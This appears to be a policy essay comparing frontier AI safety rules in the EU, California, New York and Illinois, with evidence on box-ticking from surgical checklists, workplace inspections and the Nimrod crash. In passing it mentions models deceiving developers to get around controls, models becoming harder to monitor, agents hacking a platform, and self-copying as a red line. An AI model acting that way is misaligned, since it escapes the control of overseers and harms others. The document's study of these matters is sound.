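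The AI Office could still object that a tier is not "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. This gives the regulator some basis for challenging a company whose tiers are much looser than its rivals'. That basis would be weaker if every company's tiers were loose, because the Code defines best practice as what the providers themselves accept as best.

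The required response is clearer than the limit. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must take measures before proceeding. It may have to hold the model back, restrict who can use it, or recall it. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so a company cannot avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

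### Margins and forecasts

When the company compares a model with its criteria, it must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, its safeguards fail, or users get around them. The margin must also allow for capabilities the assessment may have missed, perhaps because the testers did not try hard enough to draw them out.

Suppose the company places a tier at 60% success on a set of hacking tasks. Its earlier tests underestimated models by up to 8 percentage points, and it expects customers to gain another 7 points by connecting the model to better tools. It should then act as if a model had reached the tier at

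60 − 8 − 7 = 45%.

If a company sets a risk tier at a score of 60% and subtracts 15 points for uncertainty, it must respond when a model scores 45%. A model that scores 40% is then 20 points below the tier but only 5 points below the score that requires a response. A rival with the same tier that subtracted only 2 and 3 points for the same two uncertainties could continue until its model scored 55%. The Code requires a margin appropriate to the risk and names the uncertainties it must cover, but sets no minimum. The company that decides how much to subtract therefore also employs the people who want to release the model.

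For each risk with tiers, the company must also forecast in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on estimates it produced with other companies. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

Such a forecast expresses the margin in time, which is often the unit a manager needs. If the company expects to reach the next tier in June and that tier's safeguards take nine months to build, work must start by the previous September. Samwald and colleagues attach no penalty to a wrong forecast, and a company under pressure could be tempted to predict that it will reach the next tier later than is realistic. But the forecast also matters under the rule on proceeding, because a company that predicts an unacceptable risk soon can hardly claim afterwards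 that the risk was unforeseeable. SB 53 contains no comparable duty to forecast.

### Model Reports and their readers

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office (Samwald et al.). In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and explain how it decided to proceed. It must also supply its test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, and compare the risks with and without its safeguards. Describing its committees and affirming its commitment to safety would not meet these requirements.

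One of the items addresses Rasmussen's complaint that companies stop using a risk analysis once the plant is approved. Under the Code, a company must list the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. For its most capable models, it must usually send an update at least every six months. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

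The company completes the full assessment before release, so it has the results when it makes its decision. The regulator sees them later, since the company may deliver the report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days afterwards if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has an interim report. Customers could therefore use the model for three weeks before the full report arrives. The AI Office does not approve the model beforehand, so this delay does not break the third condition for the company's executives, but they see the boundary earlier than anyone outside the company.

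The Code also tries to get the information to the right people inside the company. Companies can meet its requirement on responsibilities by giving a board committee oversight of systemic risk and putting monitoring under a senior manager who does not also run research or product development. In Rasmussen's terms, this gives information one route to the company's leadership that does not pass through the people with the strongest interest in a release.

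### Enforcement in Europe up to December 2026

For the first year, the Commission could do little to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

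The Commission followed up in the autumn by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many there had been, how they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are useful questions about the measuring channel.

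The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify these claims, for instance about compute and test results, and urge the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Verification requires staff, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. The chairs of the Code had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone.

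### Thresholds under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving work out of the initial training run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

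AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law's text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

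This definition supplies only half of a risk threshold. It gives the severity in numbers but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". It determines which risks developers must write about, but the law does not forbid them to create such risks.

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies as a result. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. SB 53 therefore includes a requirement related to each of the four conditions. But requiring developers to describe their approach to thresholds is weaker than requiring them to define measurable tiers, including one not yet reached, as the Code does.

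The law's main strength is that the developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the developer commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold without extra safeguards, releasing one anyway breaks state law and can bring a civil penalty. If it commits only to "consider" safeguards, it need only consider them. After a material change to its framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it might loosen a threshold, release a model, and explain the change to the public afterwards.

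SB 53 also requires three kinds of report. One is a transparency report, which a developer must publish when it deploys a new model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The public can learn something about the margin from these summaries, though the developer may leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security. Much of the rest of the report, such as the languages the model supports and the developer's website, has no bearing on catastrophic risk.

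Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. This matters because a model may be dangerous for months before it is released, if it is released at all. The summaries are confidential, and the law attaches no consequence to a bad result, so the state can learn that a developer is close to a risk boundary without gaining any new power to stop it.

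Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened. For instance, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This can count even if nobody is hurt, so reporting it can warn of a boundary before anyone crosses it.

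The EU Code requires developers to report a wider range of incidents than SB 53 does. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, whether or not the breach injured anyone. The Code's wording seems to cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is less clear whether that incident met SB 53's definition.

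An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but still allows vague statements that are true. The prohibition makes the documents it requires more trustworthy than ordinary publicity.

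### The ban that New York removed

New York came closest to setting a legal limit on frontier models. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". But she had negotiated changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that removed the ban, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also dropped a duty to hire an outside auditor every year. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the ban never applied to anyone.

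The deleted ban set only an objective, like the general duty clause that Rasmussen admired in American workplace law. Its wording would have met the first condition for a visible boundary, and it would have supplied a response, since a developer could not lawfully deploy a model that crossed the boundary. But no figure or test showed where "unreasonable" began. Without guidance from a regulator, a developer might have learned where the boundary was only when a court ruled on a model the developer had already released.

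The remaining duties in New York's RAISE Act are close to those in California's law. Developers must publish a framework in which they define their own risk thresholds, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. They must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same required items for this report as California's law, including the supported languages, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

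### Audits in Illinois and the White House accord

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York had dropped such a requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

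Law firms describe the new audit duty slightly differently. DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models, while Skadden and Latham & Watkins refer to audits of a developer's compliance. An audit of a model could measure how dangerous the model is, whereas a compliance audit checks whether the developer met its obligations. DLA Piper also reports that developers must comply with their own frameworks, so much of the auditor's work will presumably consist of comparing what developers do with what their frameworks say.

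Such an audit can still make a boundary more visible. Suppose a framework requires a weapons test before every release and requires the chief executive to see the result. The auditor can check that the company ran the test and that the chief executive received the result in time. These are the second and third conditions, and outsiders otherwise have to take the company's word for them. However, the auditor would not have to decide whether the threshold was low enough, and a company that releases several models a year will have made most of its decisions before the annual audit begins.

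A federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), would give outsiders a larger role. Licensed bodies would assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so someone other than the developer would have to judge what is acceptable. The bill was still a proposal as of July 2026 and imposes no duties unless Congress passes it.

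The White House accord also includes auditors, but no law backs it, so the government cannot take a company to court under the accord for breaking its commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A board committee could pass test results to the people who decide, and an auditor could confirm that the tests took place, but none of these commitments in itself defines how much risk is too much.

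### A limit that legislators did set

The clearest limit fixed by legislators is the AI Act's ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The harm it addresses is far from catastrophic in the sense of SB 53. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

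William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains how the test works. A provider may not market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. The harder case is a general image generator that has other purposes. Its provider breaks the ban if two things are both true:

- The design or capabilities of the system make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
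- The system lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this result and correct misuse that people observe or report.

The test combines what the system can do with how well its safeguards work. A powerful image generator with good safeguards may be legal, while a weaker one without safeguards is illegal. A boundary for a frontier model would probably have to combine both factors too.

Legislators had an easier job here than they would have with biological weapons. People can recognise a forbidden image, and testers can try thousands of requests and count the failures without endangering the public. Most people also agree that the images are unacceptable, so nobody had to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a model's benefits. Even so, the law does not specify how many failures in 10,000 attempts "reliably" allows. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the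 bans until 8 January 2027, so providers must comply before they have its final interpretation.

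## When compliance becomes box-ticking and when it does not

Most of the duties that American and European laws place on frontier developers result in a document, which a company can complete without making anything safer. A company is box-ticking if it does what the requirement says but the risk is no lower than it would otherwise have been. If doing so lowers the risk, the company is following a useful routine, even if it is dull. Pilots read out the same list before every take-off and usually find nothing wrong, but the list may prevent a crash on the day someone forgets to set the flaps. A company that doesn't do what the requirement says is non-compliant, whatever happens to the risk.

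The same act can be a violation or box-ticking compliance, depending on what the rule requires. Suppose a nurse ticks a box to say that a patient has received antibiotics when nobody has given them. If the hospital requires the antibiotics, the nurse has broken the rule and made a false record. If it requires only a completed form, the nurse has complied, even though the patient is just as likely to get an infection.

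A related problem is safety clutter, which is safety researchers' term for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operations safer. Clutter doesn't improve safety even when workers do it conscientiously, whereas workers can box-tick a requirement that would be valuable if done properly. In construction research reported by AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a safety coordinator described a generic policy that was still in place although it no longer matched the work. The company should delete a policy like that. If workers are box-ticking a useful requirement, the company may instead need to keep it and check more carefully how they carry it out.

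### How compliance work can crowd out safety

People under pressure tend to work toward whatever someone will check. British safety law requires many companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, people increasingly take this to mean as low as the regulator will permit. The regulator then decides how far to reduce the risk, although the company knows its own plant better. Companies may also do more than the risk justifies, because they can't be sure what the next inspector will accept.

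A poor indicator makes this worse. The construction companies in the AIHS report treated their total recordable injury rate as a reliable sign of the risk of serious injury, which the evidence did not support. A site manager can lower that rate by preventing cut fingers while the crane becomes more dangerous. Similarly, if a regulator asks only whether an AI developer tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons, the developer has little reason to pay for a harder test.

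Compliance also takes staff time. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, although they may also prevent injuries. Suppose a developer's safety team of five has eight weeks before a release, or 40 person-weeks. Writing a risk report for one regulator takes six person-weeks, and adapting it for two others takes three each. The reports therefore take 12 person-weeks, or 30% of the team's time. Writing the first report may well reveal gaps in the testing, but reformatting it for the other regulators probably won't.

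This burden tends to grow. AIHS reports that construction companies found new requirements easy to add, particularly after an incident, and hard to remove. After a serious event, they often imposed a broad requirement on work that did not carry the same risk.

A clean record can also reassure managers more than it should. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Their team runs a test that a dangerous model fails nine times out of ten and a safe model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

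(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%.

Now suppose the only check is whether the team has filed a complete risk report, and teams with dangerous models do so as often as teams with safe ones. After a model passes this check, the chance that it is dangerous is still 10%. Managers who find this result as reassuring as the earlier one will underestimate the risk by a factor of nine. Passing a check is evidence of safety only if unsafe systems are more likely than safe ones to fail it.

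Compliance could become useless, or even harmful, in these ways. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from outside AI.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in rural Tanzania, between October 2007 and September 2008. Surgical teams went through the checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

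These hospitals did much more than hand out a checklist. Each had support from its administration and a local investigator who led the project. The investigators learned where their hospital was falling short, adjusted the checklist to fit its work, and trained the staff. Three hospitals changed where staff gave antibiotics, and the share of patients who received them correctly rose from 56% to 83% across the study.

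At one hospital, staff never completed all six safety steps that the researchers tracked, before or after the checklist was introduced, but the complication rate still fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Correct use of antibiotics had risen from 30% to 96%, and wound infections had dropped sharply. At another hospital, staff already completed all six steps for 94% of patients, and this hardly changed, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings may have helped, or something else may have improved at the same time. Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify the mechanism, and a before-and-after study without a control group cannot rule out other causes.

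From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after. The adjusted risk of death within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. Complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. A separate analysis of children's surgery in the province also found almost no change, with complications at 4.08% before and 4.12% after.

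About 700 patients in Ontario died after the later operations. About 400 would have died if the checklist had reduced deaths there by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible but a halving is very unlikely.

The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial on the study, which The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarised. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where use was also mandatory but staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, though this partly reflects which patients they were, since a team rushing to save someone's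 life may well skip the form.

Box-ticking is therefore a plausible explanation for the Ontario result, but Urbach and colleagues did not observe the operating rooms, and other explanations also fit. About 61% of the Ontario patients had day surgery, compared with roughly 10% in the earlier study, so there was less risk for the checklist to remove. Haynes and colleagues found only a small fall in deaths in their four hospitals in high-income countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The checklist may simply do less in rich countries' hospitals than the 2009 study's overall result suggested. A complete lack of training cannot easily explain the Ontario result, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had used an educational programme or other special measure, although the province did not require formal team training.

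### Random inspections in California

Better evidence that enforced rules can work comes from California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, which inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

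Inspectors often visit after a bad accident, and injury rates usually fall after a spike whether or not anyone visits, which weakened earlier research. Random selection avoids this problem because the inspected firms were no more likely than the others to improve without an inspection. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6% of the others, so the inspections do not seem to have caused closures.

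Levine and colleagues also measured injuries using workers' compensation claims, which inspections give firms no new reason to file, rather than the injury logs that the law requires firms to keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Better records had made more injuries visible, but anyone who took the logs at face value would have thought the fines had hurt workers.

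Levine concludes that the rules firms follow because of inspections are, on average, neither useless nor very costly. He is less sure how the inspections worked. Firms may have fixed specific violations, learned something from the inspector, or paid more attention to safety afterwards. If they learned about hazards they had overlooked, the visits also made a boundary more visible, as Rasmussen recommends. The study covers ordinary injuries at single-site firms with at least 10 employees in one state. Such injuries are far more common than the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address.

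### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). Charles Haddon-Cave led the official investigation, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

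Contractors and officials had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet eighteen months before the fire. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). It was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

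The executive summary of the Haddon-Cave review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, describes how drawing up the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards open, meaning that nobody had shown they were under control, and another 30% unclassified, so at most 30% could have been settled. The work had taken four years, but anyone who counted the closed hazards would have had good reason to ask whether the fleet should keep flying.

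*The Nimrod Review* also describes a defence logistics organisation whose main concern had become cutting output costs by 20% in five years. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had already pointed out low staffing and declining experience.

Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod's safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident and thinks a careful one would have done so, although critics of paperwork often cite the accident in support of their view. He had the benefit of hindsight, since he knew which pipe and which leak to look for, but an aircraft with so many unresolved hazards needed attention whichever one caused the fire. In a later lecture, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned against "paper safety" and proposed the name "Risk Cases", because the people who write these documents should be looking for dangers instead of assembling proof that there are none.

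### Where checks changed the outcome

| Case | What people checked | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Steps in the operation, aloud, as it happened | The surgical team, with local leaders and researchers involved | Fewer deaths and complications |
| Ontario | Share of operations with a completed checklist | Each hospital, for public reporting | No significant fall in deaths or complications |
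| California | The workplace itself | A state inspector | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Nimrod | Whether a safety case existed and was complete | The organisations responsible for it | Key dangers missed |

The successful checks revealed a specific danger to someone who could still act on it. A surgeon who hears that the patient is allergic to a drug can choose another, and an inspector who finds a machine without a guard can have the firm fit one. In Ontario and in the Nimrod programme, the people in charge relied instead on a record that could look satisfactory while the danger remained.

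It also matters whether a bad result changes anything. A careful reading of the Nimrod safety case would have shown the open hazards, but the aircraft kept flying. Independent checks seem less essential than one might expect, since surgical teams in the eight hospitals checked their own work and still improved. They had little reason to deceive themselves about a patient, and researchers were collecting data on the results. A company about to release a profitable product has more to gain from a favourable answer, so it needs an outside check more.

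These cases differ in many other ways, and organisations were not randomly assigned to good or bad forms of checking. So the comparison suggests where to look for box-ticking in AI governance, but it doesn't prove that any one feature prevents it.

### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City has one of the longest-running audit requirements for AI. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

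Under Local Law 144, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups. Suppose a tool selects 50 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a figure of 0.6, or even 0.2, has met the requirement. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a low ratio may embarrass the employer or help a rejected candidate sue.

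In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as job applicants would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Although they found reports from fewer than 5% of the employers, the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use the kind of software the law covers, and the law lets each employer decide whether its software plays a large enough part in decisions to count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or has no duty under it.

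The city's own supervision did little to clear this up. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential instances at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's complaint line, and most of them did not reach the department. The department therefore had little basis for taking a low number of complaints as a sign that employers were complying.

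New York's main problem so far looks more like avoidance and weak enforcement than box-ticking. A stricter duty to publish would help candidates find the audits, but it would not give employers a limit on how biased a tool can be. Frontier developers have less room to claim that a law does not cover them, because a compute threshold is more definite than a judgement about how much a hiring manager relies on software. However, they write many of their own obligations.

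### The dispute over an OpenAI release

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and an early dispute over this duty was about how to read one sentence. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without misalignment safeguards that its framework required at that level. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its users.

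OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. OpenAI believed, based on indirect tests, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The allegation is not a legal finding, and neither reading of the framework settles whether the release was dangerous. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly and OpenAI was right about the model, OpenAI broke its promise without adding much risk. If OpenAI read the framework correctly but its indirect tests missed an ability to act independently, it complied while releasing a model more dangerous than it thought. A regulator that examines only the wording would penalise OpenAI in the first case and clear it in the second, even though the second release would be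 more dangerous.

A developer could also avoid the next dispute by rewriting the sentence. If it only makes the condition about autonomy explicit, its compliance record improves but the risk stays the same. The change would still be useful if the condition is sensible, because staff would know when the safeguards apply, but it would be box-ticking if the developer made it only to escape criticism.

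Even so, the dispute shows one advantage of written frameworks. Without one, the Midas Project could only have said it thought the release was unsafe. Because OpenAI had published a commitment and described its safeguards, outsiders could compare the two, and the company had to publicly explain its reasoning about autonomy.

### The case for documentation

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that frontier developers should document much more than they do. Outsiders can see little of how these companies test their models or make decisions, so they can't verify safety claims or show who was at fault after an accident. Kierans and colleagues believe better documentation would make development safer and save responsible companies money.

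The legal part of Kierans and colleagues' argument concerns the duty of care, the standard of conduct that courts expect from someone whose activities could harm others. An American court may decide that a whole industry's usual practice is too careless. They cite a 1932 ruling that faulted tugboats for lacking working radio receivers, even though few tugboats carried them at the time, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, voluntary standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework may influence what a court considers reasonable.

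Suppose an AI developer's engineers estimate that a $2 million filter would prevent a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, five times the cost of the filter. If they write this down, the managers have to either pay for the filter or knowingly reject it, and after an accident, the victims' lawyers can show what the company knew. If nobody writes it down, the managers can more easily overlook the risk, and the lawyers will have trouble proving that anyone had thought of it.

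Liability can also discourage companies from keeping good records. A company's lawyers may advise engineers to share worrying estimates by phone rather than in writing, or to fill a report with statements too vague to use against the company. Kierans and colleagues respond that openness reduces liability for developers who act responsibly, because they can prove they took care. They cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, who confirmed that thorough records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This argument seems persuasive for a company that expects to act responsibly. A company that is cutting corners has the opposite incentive, so the law probably needs to require it to keep records and entitle someone to inspect them.

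Compensation also falls short when the harm is very large, because no company can pay for damage greater than its assets and insurance. The threat of a lawsuit therefore weakens as the possible disaster grows. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, and Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the harm itself. Documentation may have to be useful before an accident, by changing what the company does.

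Kierans and colleagues know that documentation can become superficial. They draw on research into Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. They therefore want developers to record how they engaged with a risk, which trade-offs they made, and why. Such a record is harder to fill with standard phrases, and readers can check whether the reasons make sense. But their evidence consists of arguments and examples from other industries, and they do not measure whether documentation has made any AI company safer.

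### A measurement nobody has made

No published study has directly measured whether compliance work has changed risk at a frontier developer. Anthropic has described compliance taking effort away from other safety work, but a company's account of its own workload cannot show what would have happened without the requirements. Claims that SB 53 or the EU Code has already made models safer also lack evidence of what would have happened without them.

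It is hard to tell whether a law prevents AI catastrophes, partly because catastrophes are rare and frontier developers are few. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a new law halves that chance. The expected rate would fall from one catastrophe every 10 years to one every 20. Researchers could watch for decades and still not know whether the law had worked. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9.4% fall in injuries because they had 818 workplaces and many injuries to count.

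Researchers could test whether inspections improve a company's safeguards. A regulator with the necessary powers might choose some model releases at random for close inspection, as Cal/OSHA did with workplaces, and later have independent testers attack the safeguards of every model released. If the testers succeeded less often against models from inspected releases, the inspections had probably helped. With only a few dozen releases a year, the regulator could detect only large effects. A company that improved its safeguards for one model would also probably use them for the next, which would make the effect of inspections harder to detect.

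A simpler way to check for box-ticking would be to record how often a required assessment led a company to delay a release, add a safeguard or repeat a test. A long series of reports that changed nothing would be a warning sign, although a very careful company might also produce one by fixing its problems before the formal assessment began. If regulators rewarded companies for the number of changes, companies would have a reason to record trivial ones.

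## What it takes to make a risk boundary visible

A safety assessment can delay a release only if somebody compares its result with a limit. Most leading AI companies have written down limits of some kind, but usually in words that outsiders cannot check. The tests that measure how close a model is to those limits have also become less informative as models have improved.

### Kinds of threshold

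*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits on risk, capability and training compute. Risk thresholds are the most direct of these, and other industries already use them. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

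Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis, in theory, for deciding when a model needs more safeguards. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a company that must stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to work out capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would use compute only as a first filter.

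A hypothetical calculation shows how a company might get from risk to capability. Suppose it decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack. It guesses that 20 people a year would try to use the model for this, and that 1 in 100 of them would get past its safeguards. If the model raises each successful evader's chance of carrying out an attack by *u*, the added risk is about

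20 × 1/100 × *u*.

This stays below 1 in 10,000 as long as *u* is below 1 in 2,000, so the company should set its capability threshold there. But it could hardly test for such a small effect. Even if every participant in a study failed, the study would need about 6,000 participants to show with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 1 in 2,000. The threshold also depends heavily on the guesses. If 200 people a year would try, it falls to 1 in 20,000.

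Companies therefore tend to use coarser capability thresholds, such as "meaningful" help to a novice. Testers can look for help of that size in a study they can afford, but nobody can say with much confidence what level of risk such a threshold corresponds to.

Experts broadly support having several kinds of threshold. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to take part in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 of them rated some or all of 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows their average agreement that each kind of threshold should exist. One kind is red lines, defined in the survey as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

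| Threshold | What it limits | Example | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do, given its safeguards | More safeguards once a model can guide a novice to a known weapon | 1.13 |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | A maximum increase in the chance of a major cyberattack | 1.07 |
| Red line | What a model can do, whatever its safeguards | No copying itself without human approval | 1.01 |
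| Compute | Calculation used in training | Closer scrutiny above 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.28 |

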